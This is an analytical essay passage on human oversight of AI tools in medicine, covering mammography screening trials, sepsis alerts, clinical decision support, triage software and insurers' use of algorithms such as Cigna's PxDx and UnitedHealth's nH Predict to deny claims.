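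With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other additional cancers are probably tumours that the next screening round would have found, and catching those early may well be worthwhile. Others may be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

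MASAI is the strongest evidence that a programme can use fewer human readings without finding fewer cancers. It is much weaker evidence about the readers' judgement, because it tested scores, marks and single reading together. If a radiologist reading alone missed a tumour because a low score had reassured her, the trial would record one more interval cancer but not why she missed it.

Women with lower scores also lose their second reader, and some of them have cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the software on past examinations. The version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0 percent of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader, who would also have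 seen a comparatively low score.

### Spain: no reader

A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba went further with the same software version, Transpara 1.7, in the AITIC trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI strategy classified every examination scoring 1 to 7 as normal, without a radiologist's review. Two radiologists with AI support read those scoring 8 to 10.

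Every woman had a human reading, because the researchers applied both strategies to each of the 31,301 women. Two radiologists working without AI read all of the examinations that the AI strategy left unread. This protected the women and showed what the software would have missed. However, the researchers could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, because a cancer found under either one could no longer turn up later.

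The AI strategy left 19,917 examinations unread and reduced the number of readings by 63.6 percent. It found 228 cancers and recalled 5.5 percent of women, while ordinary double reading found 198 cancers and recalled 4.8 percent. Allegretto reports that the increase in recalls met the trial's non-inferiority criterion, but OncoDaily reports that it did not. OncoDaily must be right, because recalls rose by 14.8 percent and the trial allowed a rise of only 5 percent.

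Ordinary double reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. More than half of these, 13, were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support. The other 11 were in examinations that the strategy left unread.

Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. Based on the workload figures for each type of imaging, there was about one such cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammography is based on only two cancers, but it is close to the German rate of one in 5,800. A cut-off that works for one kind of image may be considerably less safe for another.

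### Whether a quick look is worth it

Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6 percent. Recalls would have been 15.0 percent lower, instead of 2.5 percent, and radiologists would have had 56.7 percent fewer examinations to read.

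These figures are a strong argument for leaving the tagged examinations unread. If both readers spent the mean of 39 seconds on each one, they used about 3,400 hours to find 20 cancers, or 168 hours per cancer. The same calculation for untagged examinations gives less than two and a half hours per cancer. Radiologists are scarce, and they could spend those hours on patients who are more likely to be ill.

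Reading the tagged examinations also harmed some healthy women. The conferences recalled 1,885 women in whom doctors then found no cancer, or 94 for each cancer found. Even if we ignore the radiologists' time, their readings did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is worse than recalling 94 healthy women. Many people would accept that trade, but the alerts did far better, with fewer than two unnecessary recalls per cancer.

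These figures reflect how radiologists actually read the scans, often for 16 seconds in a batch, and a proper examination might find more cancers. The control group's rate suggests 36 cancers instead of 20, which would still mean a great deal of reading for each one. But this estimate leaves out every cancer that both groups missed, and the published results from Germany and Spain do not show how many women with low scores later developed interval cancers. Without that number, nobody can say how many cancers the software and the readers both miss.

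A programme could also get these gains while having radiologists read every examination. In Córdoba, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading had missed, all of them among the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. If two radiologists had also read each low-risk case, the programme would have found 239 cancers instead of 228, but this would have taken nearly 40,000 more readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 additional cancers. Having one radiologist read the low-risk cases, as in Sweden, would halve the number of additional readings and probably keep most of the benefit.

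Women may also object. Pearce, Carter and colleagues warn in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that lower participation could offset the benefits of AI, especially in Australia, where attendance is already relatively low. At the German detection rates, a programme with AI would find no more cancers than one without it if 15 percent of the women stopped coming. It seems unlikely that so many would stay away, but a programme that ended human reading for most women would require them to accept more than PRAIM did. The Spanish researchers called for further study of the safety and legality of leaving examinations unread by humans before programmes rely on the practice.

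The evidence so far suggests that two quick readings of every low-risk mammogram are a poor use of radiologists' time. This is not yet enough reason to stop reading these mammograms, because the figures all depend on the software continuing to perform as it did during the study.

### When the threshold no longer fits

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's software in the NHS. From late 2023, the software ran in the background at 12 London screening sites, where it processed mammograms from 9,266 women. Its results did not influence anyone's care.

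The researchers had set the thresholds with historical data from around 2016. They wanted the software's recall rate to exceed the first human reader's by no more than two percentage points. After about two weeks, the software was marking 11.3 percent of women for recall at one screening service, where first readers recalled 3.8 percent. At the other service, the figures were 12.3 and 5.3 percent.

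The researchers then raised the thresholds. The software's recall rate fell to 6.7 percent at one service and 10 percent at the other, while first readers recalled 4.7 percent at both, so only one service met the target. The team attributes the problem partly to new X-ray machines. In the historical data, the software had recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3 percent of those imaged on an older one. Human readers' recall rates had also fallen over the intervening years.

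A threshold that is too sensitive is easy to notice because the recall rate rises sharply and quickly. A threshold that is not sensitive enough would be much harder to notice, since the software would clear more women, radiologists would have less to do, and the missed cancers would come to light over several years. The researchers used recall rates to adjust the thresholds because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Their historical analysis needed 39 months of follow-up to count the missed cancers.

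Human reading of low-risk cases could give an earlier warning, though probably not to the individual reader. If the German software began to miss three times as many cancers and readers still caught the same share of them, a radiologist who reads 3,000 tagged examinations a year would find about three cancers instead of one among them every two years, and could easily attribute the increase to chance. Across the whole programme, readers would find about 135 instead of 45 in 20 months, which would be hard to overlook.

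A programme could instead have radiologists read a random tenth of the low-risk cases, which would save most of the time spent reading them. But in 20 months it would expect to find only four or five cancers in that sample if the software was working normally, and 13 or 14 if it had deteriorated. A smaller change might go unnoticed for years. Programmes have to expect such changes, since Vara released ten updates to its product during PRAIM and changed the underlying AI models three times.

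### Better results from less independent readers

A programme's results can improve even as its readers rely more on the software. In *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) used past mammograms from Victoria, Australia, to simulate five ways of adding AI to a screening programme. They also simulated automation bias, which improved the results of readers who worked alone but worsened those of systems with several readers.

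Copying the software can reduce missed cancers when a radiologist reads alone, but increase them when she and the software are meant to read independently. Suppose she misses 30 of 100 cancers, the software misses 20, and their misses are unrelated. If only her reading counts, copying the software reduces the number missed from 30 to 20. If the programme instead investigates whatever either of them finds suspicious, only 6 cancers are missed when she reads independently. That number rises to 20 if she copies the software, because she no longer catches the cancers it misses.

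In the simulation, keeping the software's opinion separate, by using AI as the second reader or letting it decide the cases in which it was highly confident, raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 2.5 percent and reduced human readings by 48 to 80.7 percent. In an earlier preprint of the study, Frazer (2024) also covers the Swedish approach of using AI to choose between one reader and several, and concludes that this can improve results if readers interact well with the software.

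MASAI's higher sensitivity could therefore have come from radiologists who examined every image themselves and used the marks as a second opinion. It could also have come partly from radiologists reading alone who relied on software that was better than they were. Women would benefit in both cases, at least while the software remained good. But in the second case the programme would have much less protection if the software got worse, and its current results would not show which was happening.

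Readers seem to exercise judgement over positive results. In Córdoba, radiologists read 11,384 high-scoring examinations but recalled only about 1,700 women under the AI strategy, clearing some 85 percent of the cases the software had passed on to them. It is much less certain that they are equally ready to disagree with a low score or a normal tag. In the laboratory, too, mammogram readers coped better with false alarms than with cancers the software had failed to mark.

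Ordinary double reading is not always independent either. At four of the five NHS services in Google's historical data, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. A second reader who defers to a respected colleague provides less protection than one who judges independently, so replacing that reader with software might sacrifice less independence than critics fear.

To test directly whether the normal tag weakens its readers' judgement, a screening programme could hide the tag on a random half of low-risk examinations and compare how many cancers the readers find in each half. The comparison would need about 260,000 low-risk examinations in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the German figures. The programme would therefore have to screen more than 900,000 women, about twice as many as took part in PRAIM.

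## Alerts and risk scores in hospitals and clinics

Unlike a screening radiologist, whose job is to read the examination in front of her, hospital ward staff are interrupted by software while they are busy with something else. A nurse handing out medicines gets a warning about a patient down the corridor, and she can close it in a second without looking at his chart. When warnings are frequent and mostly wrong, staff start to close them out of habit, a problem known as alert fatigue.

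Clinicians with alert fatigue dismiss alerts without considering them, while those who rubber-stamp accept them just as automatically. In both cases, nobody has really made a decision about the patient. Alert fatigue is also easy to mistake for independent judgement, because a hospital's log records each dismissed alert as an override.

### Eight patients for one case of sepsis

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition can be hard to recognise, so a warning would be useful to hospitals. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

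*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 percent chance of getting a higher score than one without it, compared with 50 percent for random scoring. According to the summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), the model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) at the usual alert threshold, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

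Staff would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. McKnight's Senior Living reports 2,552 sepsis cases. At these rates, the model would have flagged about 7,000 hospitalisations, or 18 percent of the total, caught about 840 cases and missed about 1,700.

Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a later study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

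### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems.

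The new version was better everywhere, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis, about twice the share for the original. Correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first showed they suspected sepsis, by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

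But the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. Staff using the score to predict sepsis in the next 12 hours would have to check 21 to 35 high scores for each correct one.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found much the same at three hospitals near Boston. They ran the version without local adjustment silently, so no clinician saw the alerts. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction over the following eight hours.

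| Model and setting | What is counted | Number to examine per case |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2021 validation | Flagged patients | 8 |
| Original, four health systems | Flagged patients | 7–14 |
| Version 2, four health systems | Flagged patients | 4–8 |
| Version 2, four health systems | High scores, sepsis within 12 hours | 21–35 |
| Version 2, four health systems | High scores, sepsis within 4 hours | 24–69 |
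| Version 2, Boston area | Flagged patients | 7 |
| Version 2, Boston area | Positive predictions, sepsis within 8 hours | 25 |

If checking each prediction took five minutes, staff at the Boston hospitals would spend about two hours to find each correct one. A nurse who dismissed every prediction unread would be right 96 percent of the time, much as someone who marked every mammogram normal would usually be right.

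One remedy is to mute further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend muting, although they note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the eight-hour mute, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes the software when a warning is needed. The fall may be partly an artefact, because the analysis seems to count muted hours as missed warnings even if, for example, an alert three hours before sepsis began had already warned the staff.

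All of these figures depend on what clinicians did. Wong and colleagues counted a case of sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If staff dismissed a correct alert and never treated the patient for infection, the researchers would have counted the alert as false. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this second effect was small, because the hospitals already had sepsis alerts and their sepsis rates did not change.

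### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Clinicians sometimes disregard even sound alerts. At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, experts judged nearly all of the serious alerts they reviewed to be sound, yet clinicians seldom followed them in full.

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there. As they type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the text to the language model GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

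In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included no difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

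A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the officers did about them.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | What the officer did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

The panel considered the officers' decisions clinically justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Since 82 alerts in the whole sample were neutral or unsafe, at least 634 of the other 716 cases involved good advice. Officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases overall, so in at least 439 of those with good advice and an unjustified decision, they had not followed it in full.

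By the panel's standards, officers would have done better by obeying every red alert. They would have followed 918 pieces of good advice and 42 pieces of bad advice. But this sample cannot show how officers handled cases where the software wrongly gave a green signal, and obeying the software would not help those patients. The panel also did not meet the patients. An officer may, for example, have skipped a recommended test because the patient could not afford it, and not recorded the reason.

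The officers probably read the alerts, since most of them did part of what the software recommended. They may have picked the suggestions that were quickest to carry out, because the median consultation lasted 11 minutes. Red alerts were also very common. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits with the tool that produced an initial red alert fell from 45 percent at the start to 35 percent by the end. An officer who has to stop for a critical warning in every second or third visit may no longer treat it as critical, even if it is usually right.

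Korom and colleagues interpret the fall from 45 to 35 percent as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes. The officers could also have been learning what to write in the notes to avoid alerts. Missing vital signs set off a red alert, and an officer can avoid it by measuring the patient's blood pressure and temperature, which is good care, or by writing a fuller history that doesn't change the treatment.

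The same doubt applies to one of the trial's more favourable results, in which reviewers who compared 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers with the tool. The officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so a better plan in the record doesn't prove that they had thought it through or that the patient received the treatment.

### What Penda changed to get a response

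Clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in only about 60 percent of visits, because they had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's reviewers also found many cases in which clinicians received correct advice but did not act on it. Penda therefore made the second version run automatically and spent months adjusting when it would interrupt.

The developers first considered checking the record when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back, so they moved the check to the moment the officer finished typing in a field. In testing, acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check of the unfinished note, which produced another red alert, and the cycle repeated. They also made the software more lenient about incomplete medical histories. Its demands were reasonable,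 but meeting them would have required officers to change their practice too drastically.

Korom and colleagues report that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The benefit grew once Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the tool. Employees of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, ran the study, and independent physicians rated the errors from the records. The study is reasonable evidence that the timing of an alert and the support around it affect how clinicians respond, but weaker evidence about patients' health, since the later trial found no clear difference in treatment failures.

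### Three radiology departments

System logs record what clinicians did with a flag, but not why. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments used AI tools that gave results without explanations. The radiologists made their own judgement before opening the software's result, which differed from theirs in most cases.

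Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their minds. When the software marked a possible lung nodule they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the CT scan, adjusted the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist was surprised by three marks, checked each one, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The researchers call this kind of checking "AI interrogation". It gave the radiologists a way to check whether a mark was right, though it did not reveal how the software worked.

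The breast radiologists usually glanced at an unexpected mark and dismissed it. They read images from more than 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each patient, and the software often marked harmless calcium deposits or scars that they had already considered. "I blow so many things off," one of them said. Some found the marks useful in very dense breasts, but most considered the software an extra chore.

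In the children's department, radiologists estimated the maturity of a child's bones by comparing a single X-ray of the hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The software gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and nobody could work out where the eight months came from. When the software disagreed with them, they looked at the X-ray and the book again, and rarely changed their estimate. The developers had a way to show which parts of the X-ray mattered most to the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

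Giving their own answer first therefore kept these radiologists from copying the software, but it did not make them consider its result when it differed from theirs. For that, they also needed time and something new to look at. A CT scan has hundreds of images and several ways to view them, while a hand X-ray has a single image. The chest radiologists also felt that the software found things they could miss, which gave them a reason to consider its results.

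Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the patients' later outcomes, so they could not tell whether the chest radiologists made better decisions as a result. The breast radiologists' tool may have been so poor that they were right to ignore most of its marks, but doing so risked dismissing the occasional mark that mattered.

### Nurses between the software and the doctor

A hospital can send its alerts to a small team instead of to whoever is treating the patient. Duke University's health system did this with Sepsis Watch, a deep learning tool for its emergency department. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied how rapid response nurses made it work. The nurses passed the warnings to doctors, which upset the usual hierarchy because a nurse was now calling a doctor about a patient the doctor was already treating.

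Doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the software had raised an alert, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm", she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses changed the way they worked in response, for instance by drawing on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the new tool had disrupted working relationships that somebody then had to mend. A hospital that budgets only for the software is likely to overlook this work.

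A dedicated team also sees real cases more often, which gives its members a reason to keep looking and a chance to learn which alerts to take seriously. At MetroHealth, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, version 2 of the Epic model would have flagged about 14 patients a day at the 60 percent threshold, and about three of them would have developed sepsis. One nurse who spent 15 minutes on each patient could check all of them in three and a half hours. If the hospital spread the same alerts over 100 doctors, each would get about one a week and see a real case about every five weeks.

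The nurse can reduce the burden on doctors only if she is allowed to dismiss alerts herself. Suppose one in 25 alerts is correct, and she can rule out 20 of every 24 false alerts and recognise nine in ten correct ones. About one in five of her calls to a doctor will then concern a real case, instead of one in 25. But the hospital has to accept that she will wrongly dismiss one correct alert in ten. If it forbids her to dismiss any, the doctor will be called for every alert, regardless of what the nurse finds.

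### Suggested urgency levels in emergency departments

Triage nurses in emergency departments decide how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and some now see a software suggestion first. An American tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risks of intensive care or death, of emergency surgery, and of hospital admission. Within seconds, it suggests an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with an explanation in plain language. The nurse may choose a different level.

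*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites agreement of 76 to 92 percent between such tools and expert nurses in Canada and Australia. This suggests that a nurse would choose a different level for between one in 12 and one in four patients. The figures do not show how often nurses override a suggestion they have seen, or whether patients do better when they do. If nurses who see the suggestion override it much less often than this disagreement rate, they may be deferring to the tool.

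Triage should be a good place to check whether nurses are right to override an AI's risk score, because the nurse has the patient in front of her and the outcome is often known within hours. But counting how many of the patients she moved to a more urgent level went on to need intensive care would be a flawed test. Some may avoid intensive care because her decision got them to a doctor sooner, and the hospital would then count that decision as a mistake.

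Nurses also need to feel safe enough to disagree. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention to use AI-augmented triage systems* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai that had introduced the same triage software. Their willingness to use it was related to how safe they felt at work and how risky they considered the tool. But the survey measured intentions, and a nurse who is willing to use the software may not be willing to contradict it.

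### What it costs to ignore a flag

Doctors can easily ignore a sepsis alert because dismissing it takes one click and is usually harmless, but they have more reason to follow an opioid risk score. In the United States, software calculates these scores from a patient's prescription history to warn of possible misuse or overdose. If a doctor prescribes a strong painkiller despite a high score and the patient overdoses, the record will show that she had a warning. If she refuses and the patient remains in severe pain, the harm may not appear in any log. She may also fear legal consequences if she prescribes, so she could follow the score even when there is a good explanation for it, such as a cancer patient having prescriptions from several specialists.

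If this argument is right, doctors will defer to the score, but researchers would still need to measure how often. They could compare prescriptions for similar patients just above and just below the warning threshold. If doctors were examining each case, a one-point difference in the score should barely affect treatment. A sharp drop in prescriptions at the threshold would suggest that many of them were reacting to the warning itself.

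Hospitals can change these incentives by deciding which choices clinicians must justify. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals might examine the software's results more closely if they had to explain why they overruled it. But they might also learn that agreeing is less work. For the Boston sepsis alerts, a one-minute explanation for each dismissal would mean 24 minutes of typing for every correct alert, and busy staff would soon settle on a standard phrase.

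A hospital could avoid most of that burden by having a senior clinician review a small random sample of alerts, including some that staff acted on and some they dismissed. The clinician would need to check the patient's chart as well as the reason given. If only 4 percent of the alerts are correct, a sample of 100 dismissals will contain at most a handful of serious mistakes, so the hospital would need months of sampling to tell whether its staff were dismissing alerts carefully.

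## Doctors who sign insurers' denials

American health insurers also use software to screen bills and requests for care before a doctor who works for the insurer decides and signs any refusals. Hospitals seldom publish how long their staff look at an alert, but patients who sue an insurer can ask the court to make it hand over records of how long its doctors spent on each case, along with any targets they had to meet. The lawsuits so far have produced mostly allegations, and the two largest are not close to trial.

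The insurer's doctor, usually called a medical director, does not treat the patient and will probably never find out what happened to him. Her employer also saves money when she refuses a claim. A radiologist who overrides her software takes up some of the hospital's time, but a medical director who does so also makes the insurer pay for the treatment. The only software errors she usually sees are mistaken denials, because the software can approve claims without her.

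### Cigna's list

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, introduced a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", more than a decade ago. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes the system, drawing on company documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses it accepts for each. After a patient's treatment, the software compares the procedure code on the bill with the diagnosis code. If the two match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the claim goes into a batch of proposed denials, which a medical director can sign electronically without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

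The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small bills. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor would check, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often paid the claim instead. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If each refusal had needed a $200 review, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan saved money only if doctors did not review the claims.

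### What 1.2 seconds can prove

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could have reviewed only a small share of these claims carefully. The total time comes to about 100 hours, enough for two-minute reviews of only 3,000 claims, or 1 percent.

Cigna disputes ProPublica's figure of an average 1.2 seconds per claim. ProPublica also reported that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours a day on nothing else for about 40 working days, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each claim, an upper limit that doesn't depend on the disputed figure.

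| Time per claim | Basis | Doctors' hours for 300,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | A former Cigna doctor's account of signing batches | 17 |
| 1.2 seconds | Average in the company documents | 100 |
| 9.5 seconds | Upper limit for the director with 121,000 refusals | 790 |
| 2 minutes | A short individual review, for comparison | 10,000 |

The Aberdeen radiologists who found cancers in very quick reviews had the images in front of them, whereas former employees say that Cigna's medical directors saw no patient records. Nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But a court could misread a log that measured only the final click if the doctor had studied the claims on another screen, so the lawyers would need to establish what started and stopped the clock.

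### Cigna's defence

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a California lawsuit, Cigna says that it designed PxDx to speed up the approval of necessary services. It argues that its medical directors could efficiently approve a refusal after reviewing the two codes, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, because the policies already reflected the scientific literature. It says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' case anyway. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also told ProPublica that the reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, although a patient can still be left with the bill.

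Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill gives a different one, a doctor could spend ten minutes comparing the two codes and still reach the same conclusion as the software. But then her signature adds nothing, and the insurer is wrong to present the refusal as a doctor's judgement of what the patient needed.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test. This is only one case, but it suggests that giving insurers'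 doctors more time may not be enough, since the second doctor had evidently considered the records and still defended a poor decision.

### Pushing the button

The patients in the California lawsuit had insurance plans that promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to make the refusals. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument and held that the plan could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on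 a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he ruled only that it would break the law if the doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, not that they had done so. But he dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also ruled that three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their bills and they offered no evidence in reply.

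The surviving complaint is mainly about how Cigna decides, and the patients do not have to prove that each refusal was wrong. Cigna could have broken its promise by using the list alone to decide, even if the list were perfectly accurate.

The two sides proposed to finish gathering evidence by May 2026. The patients would then ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, and Cigna would reply by 24 October 2026. The two sides left the trial date open until after the ruling on that request. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

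### Predicted days in a nursing home

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, offers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's insurance for older people. The tool came from a subsidiary called naviHealth, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. According to the complaint, nH Predict compares a patient who needs rehabilitation after a hospital stay with earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted time was up, even when the patient's own doctors advised a longer stay.

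They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction and disciplined those who did not. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and has publicly described it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

If the alleged target existed, employees would have had little freedom to treat the tool as only a guide. One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average across all her patients, she would have slightly more room, but she could keep one patient much longer only by sending others home early. Even if she examined every patient conscientiously, she might have no practical way to act on what she found.

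### What the court wants to see

UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A judge dismissed several of the families' other claims because federal law overrides those claims, but let the families argue that the company broke this promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then decided which internal records the families may see.

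On 9 March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The records must go back to November 2017, and the company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the families can check whether the incentives changed when the tool arrived. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about the work of its AI review board and about whether anyone designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The company objected that some of the requests rested on a "faulty premise" because, it said, nH Predict does not decide coverage, and the court left that dispute for later.

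The court did not order the company to release the tool's source code, data or rules, which it considered irrelevant to a claim about a broken promise. The families may therefore be able to show that staff were under pressure to follow the predictions, but not how often the predictions were wrong.

The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the families' account, but a stricter coverage policy could have had the same effect even if doctors had examined every case. Personnel records are better evidence of deference to the tool, particularly if they show what happened to employees who disagreed with it.

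Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* that the company got an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents. In its latest ruling, the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. The company wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved.

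That defence responds to an unusual measure of harm. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for review by people and got nH Predict. If a court accepts this, even members who never had a claim refused could be owed money. The court has not yet decided whether the families can represent them.

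### What appeals can show

The complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed, and calls this the tool's error rate. But it also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 refusals unchecked. The true error rate could be anything from 0.2 percent to almost 100 percent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90 percent is likely too high. A reversal can also rest on documents the first reviewer never had.

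Appeals are just as poor a source of feedback for the doctors. At these rates, a medical director who signed 1,000 refusals would hear of two appeals and could easily conclude that the other 998 patients had accepted her decision. Cigna expected appeals against only 5 percent of its PxDx refusals. Former employees said the company knew that many people would rather pay a few hundred dollars than contest a bill.

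### Contractors paid from savings

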